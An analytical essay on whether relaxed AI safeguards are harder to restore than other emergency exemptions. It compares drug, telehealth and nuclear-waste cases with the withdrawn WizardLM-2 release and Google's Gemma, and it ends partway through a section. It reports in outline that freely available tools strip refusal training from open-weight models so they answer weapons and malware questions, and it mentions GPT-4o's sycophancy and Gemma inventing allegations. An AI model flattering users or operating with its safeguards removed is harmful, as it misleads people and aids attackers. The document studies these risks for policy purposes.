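# Why relaxed AI safeguards may be harder to restore than other emergency exemptions

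## The claim and the questions to put to each case

In April 2025 OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back a faulty update to its GPT-4o model, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI ran the model on its own computers, so it could put the earlier version back. The developers of WizardLM-2 withdrew their model after its weights (the numbers that make up the model) were public, but they could not withdraw the copies that other people had downloaded.

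A safeguard is any rule, test, filter or limit meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. Governments and companies sometimes relax safeguards by removing, weakening or skipping them, either deliberately or by mistake. A government grants an emergency exemption when it suspends a safety rule because of a crisis and presents the suspension as temporary. Wars, epidemics and shortages have led to many such exemptions outside AI. The argument is that AI safeguards, once relaxed, are harder to restore than safety rules in other fields. Part of the case for this is technical, so it helps to know how a model is made and who can change it afterwards.

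### Weights, training and hosting

A current AI model is a very large network of simple units, and a weight is the strength of one connection between two of them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, that developers train a model on billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The first and largest stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are a set of numbers that anyone with access can copy.

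Developers then refine the model through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to adapt the model to a task or make it safer. In a related step, developers have the model answer prompts, score the answers, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward signal. OpenAI combines several signals, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it, and how much each signal counts shapes the finished model's behavior. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes largely from this later training. Other safeguards, such as filters that check inputs and outputs, are separate software around the model.

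A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users only send requests to it. According to Toh and Jain (2026) in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the host can watch usage, limit its rate, detect anomalies, cut off a user, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, or discontinue the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer loses all of these powers over each downloaded copy. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also places the critical boundary at the moment the weights become public.

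### Four reasons why restoration may fail

1. Nobody can recall weights. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, about the capacity of an ordinary external hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Websites that host models can delete their copy, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier for casual users and not for motivated ones. Licences do not help much either: Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes that the licence prohibited. The safeguards inside a copy also come off cheaply. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model, for less than $200 of computing.

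2. Users come to depend on the system. A relaxation usually gives somebody something, perhaps a new feature or a less cautious assistant, and taking it away gets more expensive as people build work and habits around it. David Collingridge described this pattern for technology in general in 1980. In the early stages, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen"; by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow. Part of the expense, according to *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), is that users have grown accustomed to the technology and have created social practices around it. For scale, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week at the time of the faulty update.

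3. Rivals reset their standards. Suppose that one developer drops a slow safety test and ships a month earlier. Its competitors now lose a month unless they drop the test too, and once they have, the first developer cannot bring it back alone without falling behind all of them. Economists and policy writers call this a race to the bottom. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contends that the way the United States sets risk thresholds for military use of AI is heading into one. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), competitive pressure might lead developers to discover a risk and release the system anyway, though the illustration there is Meta's conduct over Instagram and teenagers, which comes from social media and not from AI development.

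4. Training carries over to later models. OpenAI fine-tunes new versions on ideal answers written by people "or existing models". In distillation, a common way to make a cheaper model, a "student" learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger "teacher". If a developer trains one model under looser rules, its outputs can become the lessons of the next, and switching off the first model leaves those lessons in place. These pages of ordinary engineering practice establish that the route exists. How much of a given relaxation actually travels along it is an empirical matter, and a hard one to settle from outside the company.

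Dependence and competitive copying may well make AI safeguards hard to restore, but they can follow a relaxed rule in any industry, and Collingridge's point also predates language models. So none of these is a reason to think AI safeguards are harder to restore than, say, an aviation rule. The case for that rests mostly on the weights and on the carry-over through training.

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, roughly ranks fifteen developments by how far a government could reverse them. He judges the release of catastrophically dangerous models "almost impossible" to reverse and societal dependence on AI "difficult", but he considers the political influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept international inspection reversible. The ratings are his own estimates, they concern whether governments could still halt AI development,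 and his top category covers models far more dangerous than most of those released so far. Still, the order fits the mechanisms, because a new decision can remove a political obstacle but cannot remove copies of a model from unknown computers.

The argument about weights is weaker when a release adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what already available systems make possible. That may be the case for a weak model, or one that resembles many others. Some safeguards also keep working after a model is downloaded. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences that developers add later, although it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. The argument is therefore strongest where a developer has released a capable model whose only protection was its training to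 refuse.

### The reply

1. Providers can tighten hosted software quickly. A host can send a fix to every user at once, as Bengio and colleagues note, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that anyone will install an update. Few other safety rules work like that. A regulator that wants a physical product made safer has to find the units already sold, but a provider changes one system and the change reaches everybody. Hosting also helps against tampering: researchers have stripped the protections from a closed model through the provider's own fine-tuning service, but there, Toh and Jain point out, the provider can detect the attempt and revoke access.

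2. Incidents prompt reinstatement. A visible harm brings bad press, lawsuits and worried customers, and a legitimate developer, unlike a thief with a stolen copy, has a reputation and a business to protect. On this view a relaxation carries the means of its own correction, because the harm that it causes creates the pressure to end it. Collingridge himself did not think his dilemma insurmountable. He favoured arrangements that adapt as evidence comes in, and an incident is evidence that few people can ignore.

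Hosted software can be changed quickly, but this advantage depends on the host holding the only copy, and theft would end it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they warned that current security may not stop sophisticated attackers. Speed also doesn't help until somebody decides to act. The second part of the reply addresses that decision, but it applies unevenly because it depends on people seeing a harm and tracing it to a particular relaxation. Several small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one without any single event for newspapers to report. Some harms are also severe enough that even one incident is unacceptable.

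The reply therefore has very little force for models with downloadable weights. The remaining disagreement is about hosted models, where the provider can technically restore a safeguard within a day. The question is whether users who depend on the relaxed model, competitors with looser safeguards, or the contents of the next training run will prevent the provider from restoring it or make the restored safeguard ineffective.

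### Restored in rule and restored in effect

Suppose a coastal state suspends its catch limit for cod during a food shortage and reinstates it a year later, when the shortage ends. The limit is then restored in rule, meaning that it is formally in force again and an inspector can fine anyone who breaks it. But the cod may need ten years to recover. Until they do, the safeguard is not restored in effect, because the risk it existed to prevent, the collapse of the stock, remains higher than before the suspension. With a suspended speed limit, rule and effect return more or less together, because most drivers slow down the same day the signs go back up.

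Relaxed AI safeguards can resemble either case. Switching a filter back on in a hosted chatbot is similar to the speed limit case, at least for harms that stop when the output stops. A developer that reinstates its testing policy after publishing untested weights is in the fishing ministry's position, and arguably a worse one, because cod can breed back, whereas downloaded copies of the weights remain usable.

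Even if no weights leak, dependence on an AI system can leave a restored rule with little effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation may keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it increasingly difficult to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Its right to withdraw may then be only nominal, so the question is whether it can reverse the delegation in practice. The remedies the paper names are independent fallback systems, staff who keep the old skills, and tested transition procedures.

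A safeguard is restored in effect when the risk is back to about what it was before the relaxation. This is hard to measure because other risks change in the meantime. If rivals release stronger models in the months after a relaxation, the relaxation adds less and less to the total risk, and the safeguard can seem restored when other risks have merely grown. For most AI cases, nobody has measured the risk before the relaxation or after the restoration, so we have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether copies still circulate or whether users can still get the forbidden output.

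### Five questions for each case

The same five questions apply to every case, and they keep the argument and the reply from each picking its favourite examples.

1. Who relaxed which safeguard, and why? A mistake and a policy need separate treatment, because a policy has supporters who will defend it.
2. Who had the power to restore it? For a hosted model this is normally the provider. For a rule in a contract or a statute it may be a government, a court or the other party, and for downloaded weights there may be nobody.
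3. How long did the restoration take? The time to restore runs from the day the harm became public knowledge to the day the safeguard returned. This flatters anyone who hid a problem: a company that knew for months and acted three days after the first news story gets a time of three days.
4. How complete was it? The safeguard may have returned in rule, in effect, in both or only for some users, countries or products.
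5. What could nobody recover? Candidates include downloaded copies, harm to particular people, the standards that rivals have meanwhile abandoned, and traits that a later model has picked up in training.

### Few of these relaxations were emergencies

Very few AI relaxations have come with a declaration of emergency, although the law does provide for emergency exemptions. Article 46 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, allows an authority to approve a high-risk AI system before it has passed its conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements), for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The approval lasts only for a limited period while the assessment goes ahead. The European Commission's *Recital 130* explains that rapid access to a new technology may be crucial to the safety of people or of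 society as a whole. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, notes that Defense Department strategy documents call for a "wartime" posture toward eliminating blockers. Unlike an Article 46 approval, a posture has no expiry date.

Most of the AI relaxations recorded from 2023 to 2026 came from competition, haste or error, so they are only partial proxies for a wartime or crisis exemption. What they show about weights should apply almost unchanged in a crisis, because copying works the same way whatever the motive for a release. The politics may differ. Toda Peace Institute's *When the guardrails come off* warns that "emergency powers outlast emergencies", drawing partly on surveillance powers that governments justified by counter-terrorism. But a declared emergency has an identifiable end, while competition between companies does not, so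 these cases may make restoration look harder than it would be after a crisis. They may also make it look easier, because nobody campaigns to keep a mistake, whereas a ministry would defend a wartime exemption.

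## How three other emergency exemptions ended

Whether AI safeguards are harder to restore depends on what they are compared with. Three exemptions that the United States made under pressure, none involving AI, had very different outcomes. Regulators withdrew the emergency authorisation of a COVID-19 drug after 79 days. Congress has been renewing a pandemic exception in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, since 2020. At Hanford, a site in Washington State that made plutonium for nuclear weapons, production stopped decades ago, but the clean-up has decades to go. The contrast is a useful baseline, but three contrasting cases cannot show how often each outcome occurs.

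### Hydroxychloroquine: 79 days

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a drug for a disease only after trials have shown that it works. In an emergency it can authorise a use on weaker evidence, if it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks (FDA, 2020). On 28 March 2020 the agency decided that hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two old malaria drugs, met that test for COVID-19. The request came from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the federal body that develops and buys medicines for emergencies. The authorisation, which FDA later revoked, covered only tablets from the national stockpile, and only hospital patients weighing at least 50 kg who could not join a clinical trial.

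The evidence was thin. Laboratory tests had shown activity against the virus, a brief Chinese report described improvement in 100 patients, and a French survey of 20 patients found that the drug reduced the amount of virus. The FDA also considered that other countries, including China and Korea, already recommended the drugs in their treatment guidelines. One country's looser standard thus became part of another's reason for loosening its own. Under the argument about AI, rivals would influence each other in the same way, but more strongly.

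Within a month, on 24 April, the FDA cautioned doctors against using the drugs for COVID-19 outside hospitals and trials, because of heart rhythm problems. By 6 May its reviewers had found 109 reports of serious cardiac events in people who took them for COVID-19, and 25 of those people had died. The evidence was limited because in 92 of the 109 cases the patient was also taking another drug that can disturb the heart's rhythm in the same way. The reviewers also could not calculate a rate, because nobody knew how many people had taken the drugs.

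The RECOVERY trial, which Oxford University sponsored, randomly assigned 1,542 hospital patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,132 to usual care. In the preliminary results, 25.7% of the first group and 23.5% of the second died within 28 days. The difference could be chance, but the investigators announced on 5 June that the data ruled out any meaningful benefit. FDA pharmacologists had meanwhile reworked the dose calculations and found that the recommended doses would leave far too little of the drug in the lungs to stop the virus, while a sufficient dose would be toxic. On 15 June BARDA asked the FDA to revoke the authorisation, and the FDA did so the same day. The time to restore was 52 days from the April warning, or ten days from the trial result.

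Doctors had largely stopped giving COVID-19 patients hydroxychloroquine before the FDA revoked its authorization. Bradley, Emmons-Bell and colleagues (2021), in *Repeated cross-sectional analysis of hydroxychloroquine deimplementation in the AHA COVID-19 CVD Registry*, followed 13,957 COVID-19 patients at 85 US hospitals. The share of patients who received the drug fell from 55.2% in March and April 2020 to 4.8% in May and June and 0.8% in July and August. Some of the May and June patients arrived after the revocation, but an average that low over both months means that most hospitals had given up the drug before the FDA acted. New prescriptions at retail pharmacies also fell. Bull-Otterson, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Hydroxychloroquine and Chloroquine Prescribing Patterns by Provider Specialty*, counted 222,382 in March 2020, about seven times the figure for March 2019, and 37,537 in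 May.

This was unusual, because ineffective treatments tend to disappear slowly and unevenly. Bradley and colleagues suggest that the practice had not had time to become a habit, that doctors had not yet settled their opinions, and that there was no national programme to dismantle. They did not test these explanations, but all three describe a lack of dependence on the practice.

Hydroxychloroquine remained in circulation after the revocation. By 22 May the stockpile had sent about 2.4 million seven-day courses to state and local authorities, while hospitals had reported outcomes for only 1,763 patients. Business Insider reported that 63 million tablets were still in federal storage. The FDA did not order the return of tablets already distributed from the stockpile, and patients in the middle of a course could finish it. The drug remained legal to distribute because the agency had long ago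 approved it for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. KVIA reported that people with those illnesses had trouble finding it after President Trump began promoting it for COVID-19.

Some demand also continued after the official verdict. UCLA Health's *Ivermectin, hydroxychloroquine prescriptions during the COVID-19 pandemic soared far above pre-pandemic levels* reports nearly three million COVID-related outpatient prescriptions, costing $272 million, between January 2020 and June 2023. The total covers both hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that also failed against COVID-19. Hydroxychloroquine prescriptions peaked in March 2020 and ivermectin prescriptions in August 2021, so much of the later demand was probably for ivermectin, which the stockpile authorisation never covered.

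### Medicare telehealth: renewed since 2020

Before the pandemic, Medicare generally paid for a remote consultation only if the patient was in a medical facility in a rural area. In 2020 Congress suspended those limits. Patients anywhere in the country could talk to a doctor from home, more kinds of practitioner could bill for remote consultations, and a telephone call was enough for some services. The old rule limits payment and is only loosely a safety rule, but the case is comparable because Congress suspended the rule for an emergency and gave the suspension an end date.

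Congress has since moved that date again and again. Foley & Lardner's *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities*, by a law firm, lists the acts that extended the exceptions or made parts of them permanent. Together with the law that followed, the series runs:

1. the Consolidated Appropriations Acts of 2021, 2022 and 2023;
2. the American Relief Act, 2025;
3. the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2025, under which the exceptions ran to 30 September 2025;
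4. the continuing appropriations act of November 2025, which carried them to 30 January 2026;
5. the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026, which carries them to 31 December 2027.

The old limits returned twice. Congress let the exceptions lapse on 1 October 2025, when it failed to fund the government, and restored them on 12 November. They lapsed again after 30 January 2026 until 3 February, when, according to McGuireWoods' *Understanding Congress' Latest Extension of Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities* (2026), President Trump signed the latest extension. Both times Congress made the fix retroactive. PALTmed's *CMS Issues Update on Processing Medicare Claims Impacted During Government Shutdown* (2025) describes how the November act reinstated payment from 1 October.

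The first lapse gives a rough measure of how much telemedicine depended on the exemption. Health Law Advisor's *Congress Creates Yet Another Cliff for Medicare Telehealth Extensions* (2025) cites a Brown University brief that found telemedicine visits in traditional Medicare fell by 24% in the first 17 days of October. PYMNTS reports a 13% fall in Medicare Advantage, the version that private insurers run. Most visits continued even though the general rule no longer covered them, partly because the old limits no longer apply to mental health care. Some clinics also presumably expected Congress to pay eventually, which it did.

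Clinics have also arranged their work around the exceptions. The American College of Physicians advises practices that a future expiry would mean cancelling appointments, warning patients, checking whether another insurer will pay, and reconsidering schedules, billing and technology investments. Practitioners' associations lobby to keep the exceptions. ASHA (2026), which represents audiologists and speech-language pathologists, credited its members' advocacy for the latest extension and said it would keep pushing for permanence. It also noted that Congress had separated the new expiry date from government funding deadlines, which makes an accidental lapse less likely. The CONNECT for Health Act, now before Congress, would make the exceptions permanent. Hardly anybody opposes them, and Foley & Lardner found little disagreement in Congress about keeping the access.

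An expiry date did not end the telehealth exemption. The EU's AI Act also puts a time limit on its emergency approvals, and the telehealth record suggests that such a limit works only if somebody wants the old rule back when the date arrives. Congress never prepared a staged return to the old rule like the one the FDA planned for its pandemic policies on medical devices. Patients would have lost telehealth suddenly at each deadline, so it was easier for Congress to vote for renewal.

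The vote may also have been right. An emergency can reveal that a rule was doing little good, and Congress has already made some remote care permanent, including mental health care and monthly visits for people on home dialysis. Users may object to an old rule's return because they have come to depend on the exemption or because they have learned that the rule did little good. Telling which is true requires comparing results under the two rules, since the number of complaints can't settle it. The same difficulty arises whenever a company keeps a relaxed AI safeguard because users like it.

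### Hanford: the practices ended and the waste stayed

The US government built Hanford in 1943 to make plutonium for the atomic bomb and kept producing it there through most of the Cold War. Production left large amounts of radioactive and chemical waste. Under pressure to produce, the site's operators stored the most dangerous liquids in underground tanks and discharged huge volumes of less radioactive liquid into the soil, and some of it reached the groundwater. Nobody granted a formal exemption with an end date. For decades the weapons programme largely supervised itself, in secret, with urgency as the justification.

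Ordinary rules returned in 1989 with the Tri-Party Agreement, which binds the Department of Energy (DOE), the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Washington State's Department of Ecology to a schedule of clean-up milestones. The agreement restored the formal safeguard, but restoring it in practice requires treating the tank waste and cleaning the ground, and DOE's estimates for that work have changed a great deal.

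- In early 2016 DOE put the remaining cost at $107.7 billion, with most of the work done by 2060, as Cary reported for the *Tri-City Herald*.
- In January 2019 the range was $323 billion to $677 billion, and completion had slipped to 2095, according to EPA (2025).
- In 2022 it was $300 billion by 2078 at the low end and $640 billion by 2087 at the high end, figures that the campaign group behind Hanford Challenge's *An Unrealistic, Misleading Snapshot of the Scope, Schedule, and Cost* quotes from DOE's report.
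- In April 2025 it was $364 billion to $589.4 billion, with clean-up finished in fiscal year 2086 and long-term stewardship until 2100, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE report says Hanford cleanup costs $72 billion above 2022 estimate*.

By then, DOE had spent $65 billion. It expects to keep a federal presence at the site "well beyond FY 2100", according to the 2025 report, as quoted in Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business' *Hanford cleanup to cost tens of billions more, take years longer* (2025). Cary explained that the high estimate fell between 2022 and 2025 because DOE and the state agreed on a more efficient way to treat the tank waste. So what counts as finishing the job is partly negotiated.

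Even the 2086 date assumes money that Congress may not provide. The Washington State Department of Ecology calculates that meeting the milestones would take $6.15 billion in 2026 and $6.76 billion in 2027. DOE's whole clean-up office, which is responsible for 15 active sites, had about $8.5 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE nuclear cleanup costs, schedule delays continue to rise, GAO says* (2026). Hanford's 2026 work alone would take nearly three quarters of that. Because the damage is too expensive to repair on time, the three parties try to renegotiate the milestones when money runs short, even though the rule has been reinstated. The state told the Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business that it keeps its right to enforce the milestones.

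Of the three cases, Hanford is the most like a release of model weights, but the weights are harder to clean up. Hanford's waste is in one place, has a legal owner, and can be reduced with money and time, whereas no amount of money would be enough to find every downloaded copy of a model. However, a released model adds less risk as better models appear, while new waste elsewhere does not make Hanford's any less dangerous.

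### What is left of the word "harder"

Irreversible effects and dependence are not unique to AI, so finding one of them in an AI case does not support the claim that AI safeguards are harder to restore than safeguards relaxed in other emergencies. Supporting that claim would require evidence from the AI cases that these obstacles are more common in AI, set in faster, or combine in a worse way.

How common this problem is remains the hardest thing to establish. Every release of open weights allows copying that nobody can reverse, and few drug authorisations or payment waivers have a similarly irreversible effect. But many AI safeguards protect hosted models, where this does not apply. The frequency therefore depends on what share of relaxations involve released weights, and a handful of well-documented cases is too few to estimate that share.

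The speed of these cases supports the argument about weights more than the argument about dependence. Hanford's waste built up over decades, while a model's weights can spread as soon as someone posts them. Dependence takes longer to form, and rapid adoption alone is weak evidence of it. More than half of the patients in the hospital registry received hydroxychloroquine in the spring of 2020, but almost none did by the summer. Doctors could easily go back to usual care. Telehealth, by contrast, became part of schedules and budgets over years of renewals. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, the useful facts are how long they have relied on the relaxed version and what they could use instead.

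The evidence on hydroxychloroquine was also clearer than the evidence from AI incidents, which is rarely as conclusive. The RECOVERY trial compared death rates among more than 4,600 patients, and its result was difficult to dispute. Most evidence about AI harm is more like the FDA's 109 reports of cardiac problems, which were alarming but did not show how often the problems occurred or whether the drug caused them. If that is typical, an AI incident may well create pressure to restore a safeguard without providing the evidence needed to overcome opposition from people who want to keep it relaxed.

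The two obstacles are worse together, because dependence delays the decision to restore safeguards and irreversible effects accumulate during the delay. Telehealth created dependence but no permanent damage, so Congress could still return to the old limits by doing nothing. Hanford had both obstacles during the Cold War, and waste accumulated for as long as the government wanted plutonium. Since the combination has occurred outside AI, it would make AI safeguards harder to restore only if AI can compress the process from decades into months. None of the three exemptions had an equivalent of the carry-over from one model to its successors through training.

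## WizardLM-2: a model withdrawn after its weights were public

Unlike Hanford's waste, which stayed on one site, the weights of WizardLM-2 reached other people's computers within hours, even though Microsoft deleted the official copy almost at once.

A team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing released WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024, according to a copy of the release note on Hugging Face (2024), the main website for sharing AI models. The model came in three sizes, and the largest was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model that the French company Mistral AI had published the week before. The licence let anyone copy, change and redistribute the files.

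A few hours later the team took the model down. In an apology reproduced in Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024), the team said that it had not released a model for months, did not know the new release process and had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing. Microsoft required this test, which measures how readily a model produces insults, threats, sexual content and similar text. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* reprints a passage in which The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication. According to Teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*, the team promised to run the test quickly and then release the model again.

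By then, 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported, several people had downloaded the files and uploaded them again to Hugging Face and GitHub. Microsoft declined to comment. The deletion also drew attention to the model. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for paying customers and already had WizardLM-2 on its servers, described Reddit users clamouring for a model they presumed was toxic. More copies may have ended up in circulation than if Microsoft had left the files up and published the test results a week later.

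Copies are still easy to find. In July 2026, one re-upload on Hugging Face, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads for the preceding month, and the commercial host Featherless still offers the same copy (*WizardLM 2 8x22B*, 2024). The download figure does not measure how many people use the model, since one automated system can download the same files many times. Wiggers (2025), in *Tencent hires WizardLM team, a Microsoft AI group with an odd history*, reported that the team's members had left Microsoft for the Chinese company Tencent.

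Microsoft never suspended the rule as a policy, and it resumed enforcement the same day. The time to restore was therefore about zero days, but resuming enforcement made no difference to anyone who already had the files.

### What the missed test would have found

OctoAI took up the question Microsoft had left open and ran a toxicity test on the copy with Vijil, a company that sells evaluations of AI systems. Vijil put 9,900 prompts to WizardLM-2, to the Mixtral model it was built on, and to Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a popular chat model. A separate program judged whether each answer was toxic. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, the underlying model 89.46 and the chat model 92.93.

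The chat model's total of 92.93 can't be an average of its category scores, which were all at least 95.4, and OctoAI did not explain the calculation. Weighting each category by its number of prompts gives about 98.9 for WizardLM-2, 98.6 for the chat model and 90.4 for the underlying model. By that measure, WizardLM-2 was about as clean as an ordinary chat model. It did worse than the other two models in one small category of 50 prompts designed to provoke a bad answer, failing two while they failed none.

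Both companies had products to sell, and a toxicity test does not measure whether a model helps with weapons or hacking. Still, the result suggests that Microsoft withdrew a fairly harmless model. Anyone who wanted toxic text could already download the more toxic Mixtral model that WizardLM-2 was built on, so the release probably added no risk of that kind. The case is good evidence that a released model stays available, but it provides no evidence that the consequences are serious. Judging how bad an irreversible release can be requires looking at more capable models.

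### The controls that a host has and a developer loses

 

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds the labelling of AI-generated output to the list of powers that a host keeps and a developer loses once the weights are out. A host can label everything the model produces. Downloading changes each control as follows.

| Control | While the provider hosts the model | Once somebody has a copy |
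|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The provider sees requests and can look for abuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Revoking access | The provider closes the account | The user keeps the files |
| Updating | One change reaches every user | Each user decides whether to install it |
| Filters and labels | They run on the provider's computers | The user can leave them out |
| Switching off | The provider ends the service for everyone | The developer can only stop offering its own copy |

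Some of this power passes to other companies. OctoAI, for example, could have cut off its own customers, but not anyone running a private copy. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes how the model can then change hands without the developer being able to see or influence it. A developer that wanted to measure whether a safeguard had been restored in practice would not know where the copies were.

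Google ran into the same limit in autumn 2025 with Gemma, its family of open-weight models. Senator Marsha Blackburn complained in a letter that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her and linked to fake news articles. On 31 October, hours after she published the letter, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website where developers can try out models. Whitwam (2025), in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*, found the company vague about its reasons. According to VentureBeat, Google's stated aim was "to prevent confusion". Google kept Gemma available to developers through its programming interface.

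The weights also stayed available. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, quotes a second letter in which she objected that developers had already exported the weights into hundreds of applications, and that removing Gemma from one website did not affect those applications. She put the downloads at more than 200 million. She also pointed out that Gemini, Google's hosted model, did not invent allegations when asked the same question. Google had replied that such errors are a known weakness of all language models and that Gemma was a tool for developers, not a consumer product.

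Her demand was "Shut your AI models down completely until you can control them." Google could have done that with Gemini, but it had no way to do it with Gemma. Later, in *Gemma 3 API not working*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users reported that the Gemma 3 models had stopped responding through Google's own service, while Gemma 4 still worked. Copies of Gemma 3 running on people's own computers would not have been affected.

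### Protections inside a downloaded copy

Refusal training, unlike a filter, is included when someone downloads a model's weights. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested how easily users can undo it. They found that freely available software could remove the protections from models by Meta and Google, and that the altered versions answered questions about weapons and malware that the originals had refused. The Irish Times republished the Financial Times article as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

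The creator of one such tool told the newspaper that, by his own figures, people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. Google called the problem a known technical challenge for all open models and said it tests its open models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment. The method does not easily work on hosted models such as Claude or ChatGPT, because outsiders do not have the weights.

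The earlier experiment on Llama 2, which cost less than $200, needed people who knew how to fine-tune a model. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that removing safeguards is now much easier for the average person. An altered version is also a new set of weights, which nobody can recall either. Safeguards can also be weakened unintentionally. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training.

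In one respect, the problem is worse than the WizardLM-2 case suggests. Even if Microsoft had run its test and trained the model further until it passed, a user could still have undone that training. Refusals in an open-weight model are a default setting that deters people who won't go to the trouble of changing it.

### A welfare model of the decision to release

Whether that matters depends on who gains from the release. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, set up a mathematical model of the question. A laboratory already has a model that people could use for attack or defence, and it chooses between four policies:

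1. controlled access, where the laboratory hosts the model or approves each user;
2. a defender-first window, where selected defenders get early access and public release follows;
3. immediate release of the weights with default safeguards;
4. immediate release of the weights with minimal restrictions.

Three groups use the model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or a well-funded criminal group, can get a comparable model elsewhere by stealing one, imitating a hosted model or using a foreign release. Defenders can also find substitutes but may take longer. Opportunistic attackers have few resources and mostly depend on what is free and easy to get.

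The central variables are the rates at which adversaries and defenders find a substitute while the laboratory withholds its own model, written λ_S and λ_D. Commey assumes 0.95 and 0.70 per year for the baseline, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Each policy then receives a welfare score:

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b is the flow of benefits from access, H is the flow of harm, and ρ is the discount rate, which makes later years count for less. The last term, I, is a one-time amount for losses that persist because nobody can recall the weights.

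The main result is that withholding gives adversaries more discounted access than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. A group that finds a substitute at time T and keeps it gets e^(−ρT)/ρ discounted years of access. The average over the possible values of T is λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)], which rises with λ. With the baseline values, including a discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get about 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90.

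Release closes that gap because everyone gets the model at once. Suppose the model is equally useful to adversaries and defenders, and count full access as 1. One year ahead, release adds e^(−λ) to a group's expected capability, which is about 0.39 for the adversaries and 0.50 for the defenders. The opportunistic attackers gain almost the full 1 because they had hardly any other way to get that capability. That serious adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders is therefore a reason to release, but the number of casual attackers is a reason not to.

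At the baseline, the best policy was a defender-first window of 1.72 years, with a score of −1.067. Release with safeguards was close behind at −1.112, followed by controlled access at −1.459 and minimally restricted release at −1.955. Commey also varied thirteen inputs over 2,048 combinations. Release with safeguards scored best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. These shares depend heavily on the assumptions and are not probabilities. Controlled access scored best in 7.7% of combinations when the inputs varied over narrow ranges and in 32.3% when they varied over wide ones.

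Irreversibility enters the model only through I, which the baseline sets at 0 for controlled access, 0.38 for release with safeguards and 0.52 for minimally restricted release. Release with safeguards scores 0.347 higher than controlled access, so raising its I from 0.38 to about 0.73 would reverse the order. The main set of variations stops at 0.65. Commey calls the values illustrative and notes that a high enough I can put release below controlled access however quickly adversaries find substitutes.

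A more basic limitation, for the question of restoring safeguards, is that the laboratory in the model commits to a policy at the start and never learns anything that would make it change course. But the main advantage of hosting is that the provider can react to bad news. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a company can publish a closed model later but can't reverse a publication. A single sum fixed in advance is a poor measure of the value of keeping that choice, which would be largest for a model whose dangers nobody yet understands.

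WizardLM-2 fits the framework easily. Everyone already had a close substitute, Mixtral-8x22B, so releasing WizardLM-2 added almost nothing for any of the three groups.

### Ageing, catching up and defence

One reply is that released models go out of date, as WizardLM-2 has. Its Hugging Face page lists a score of 17.56 out of 100 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 22.28 on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Current models score far higher, so an attacker in 2026 has little reason to choose WizardLM-2.

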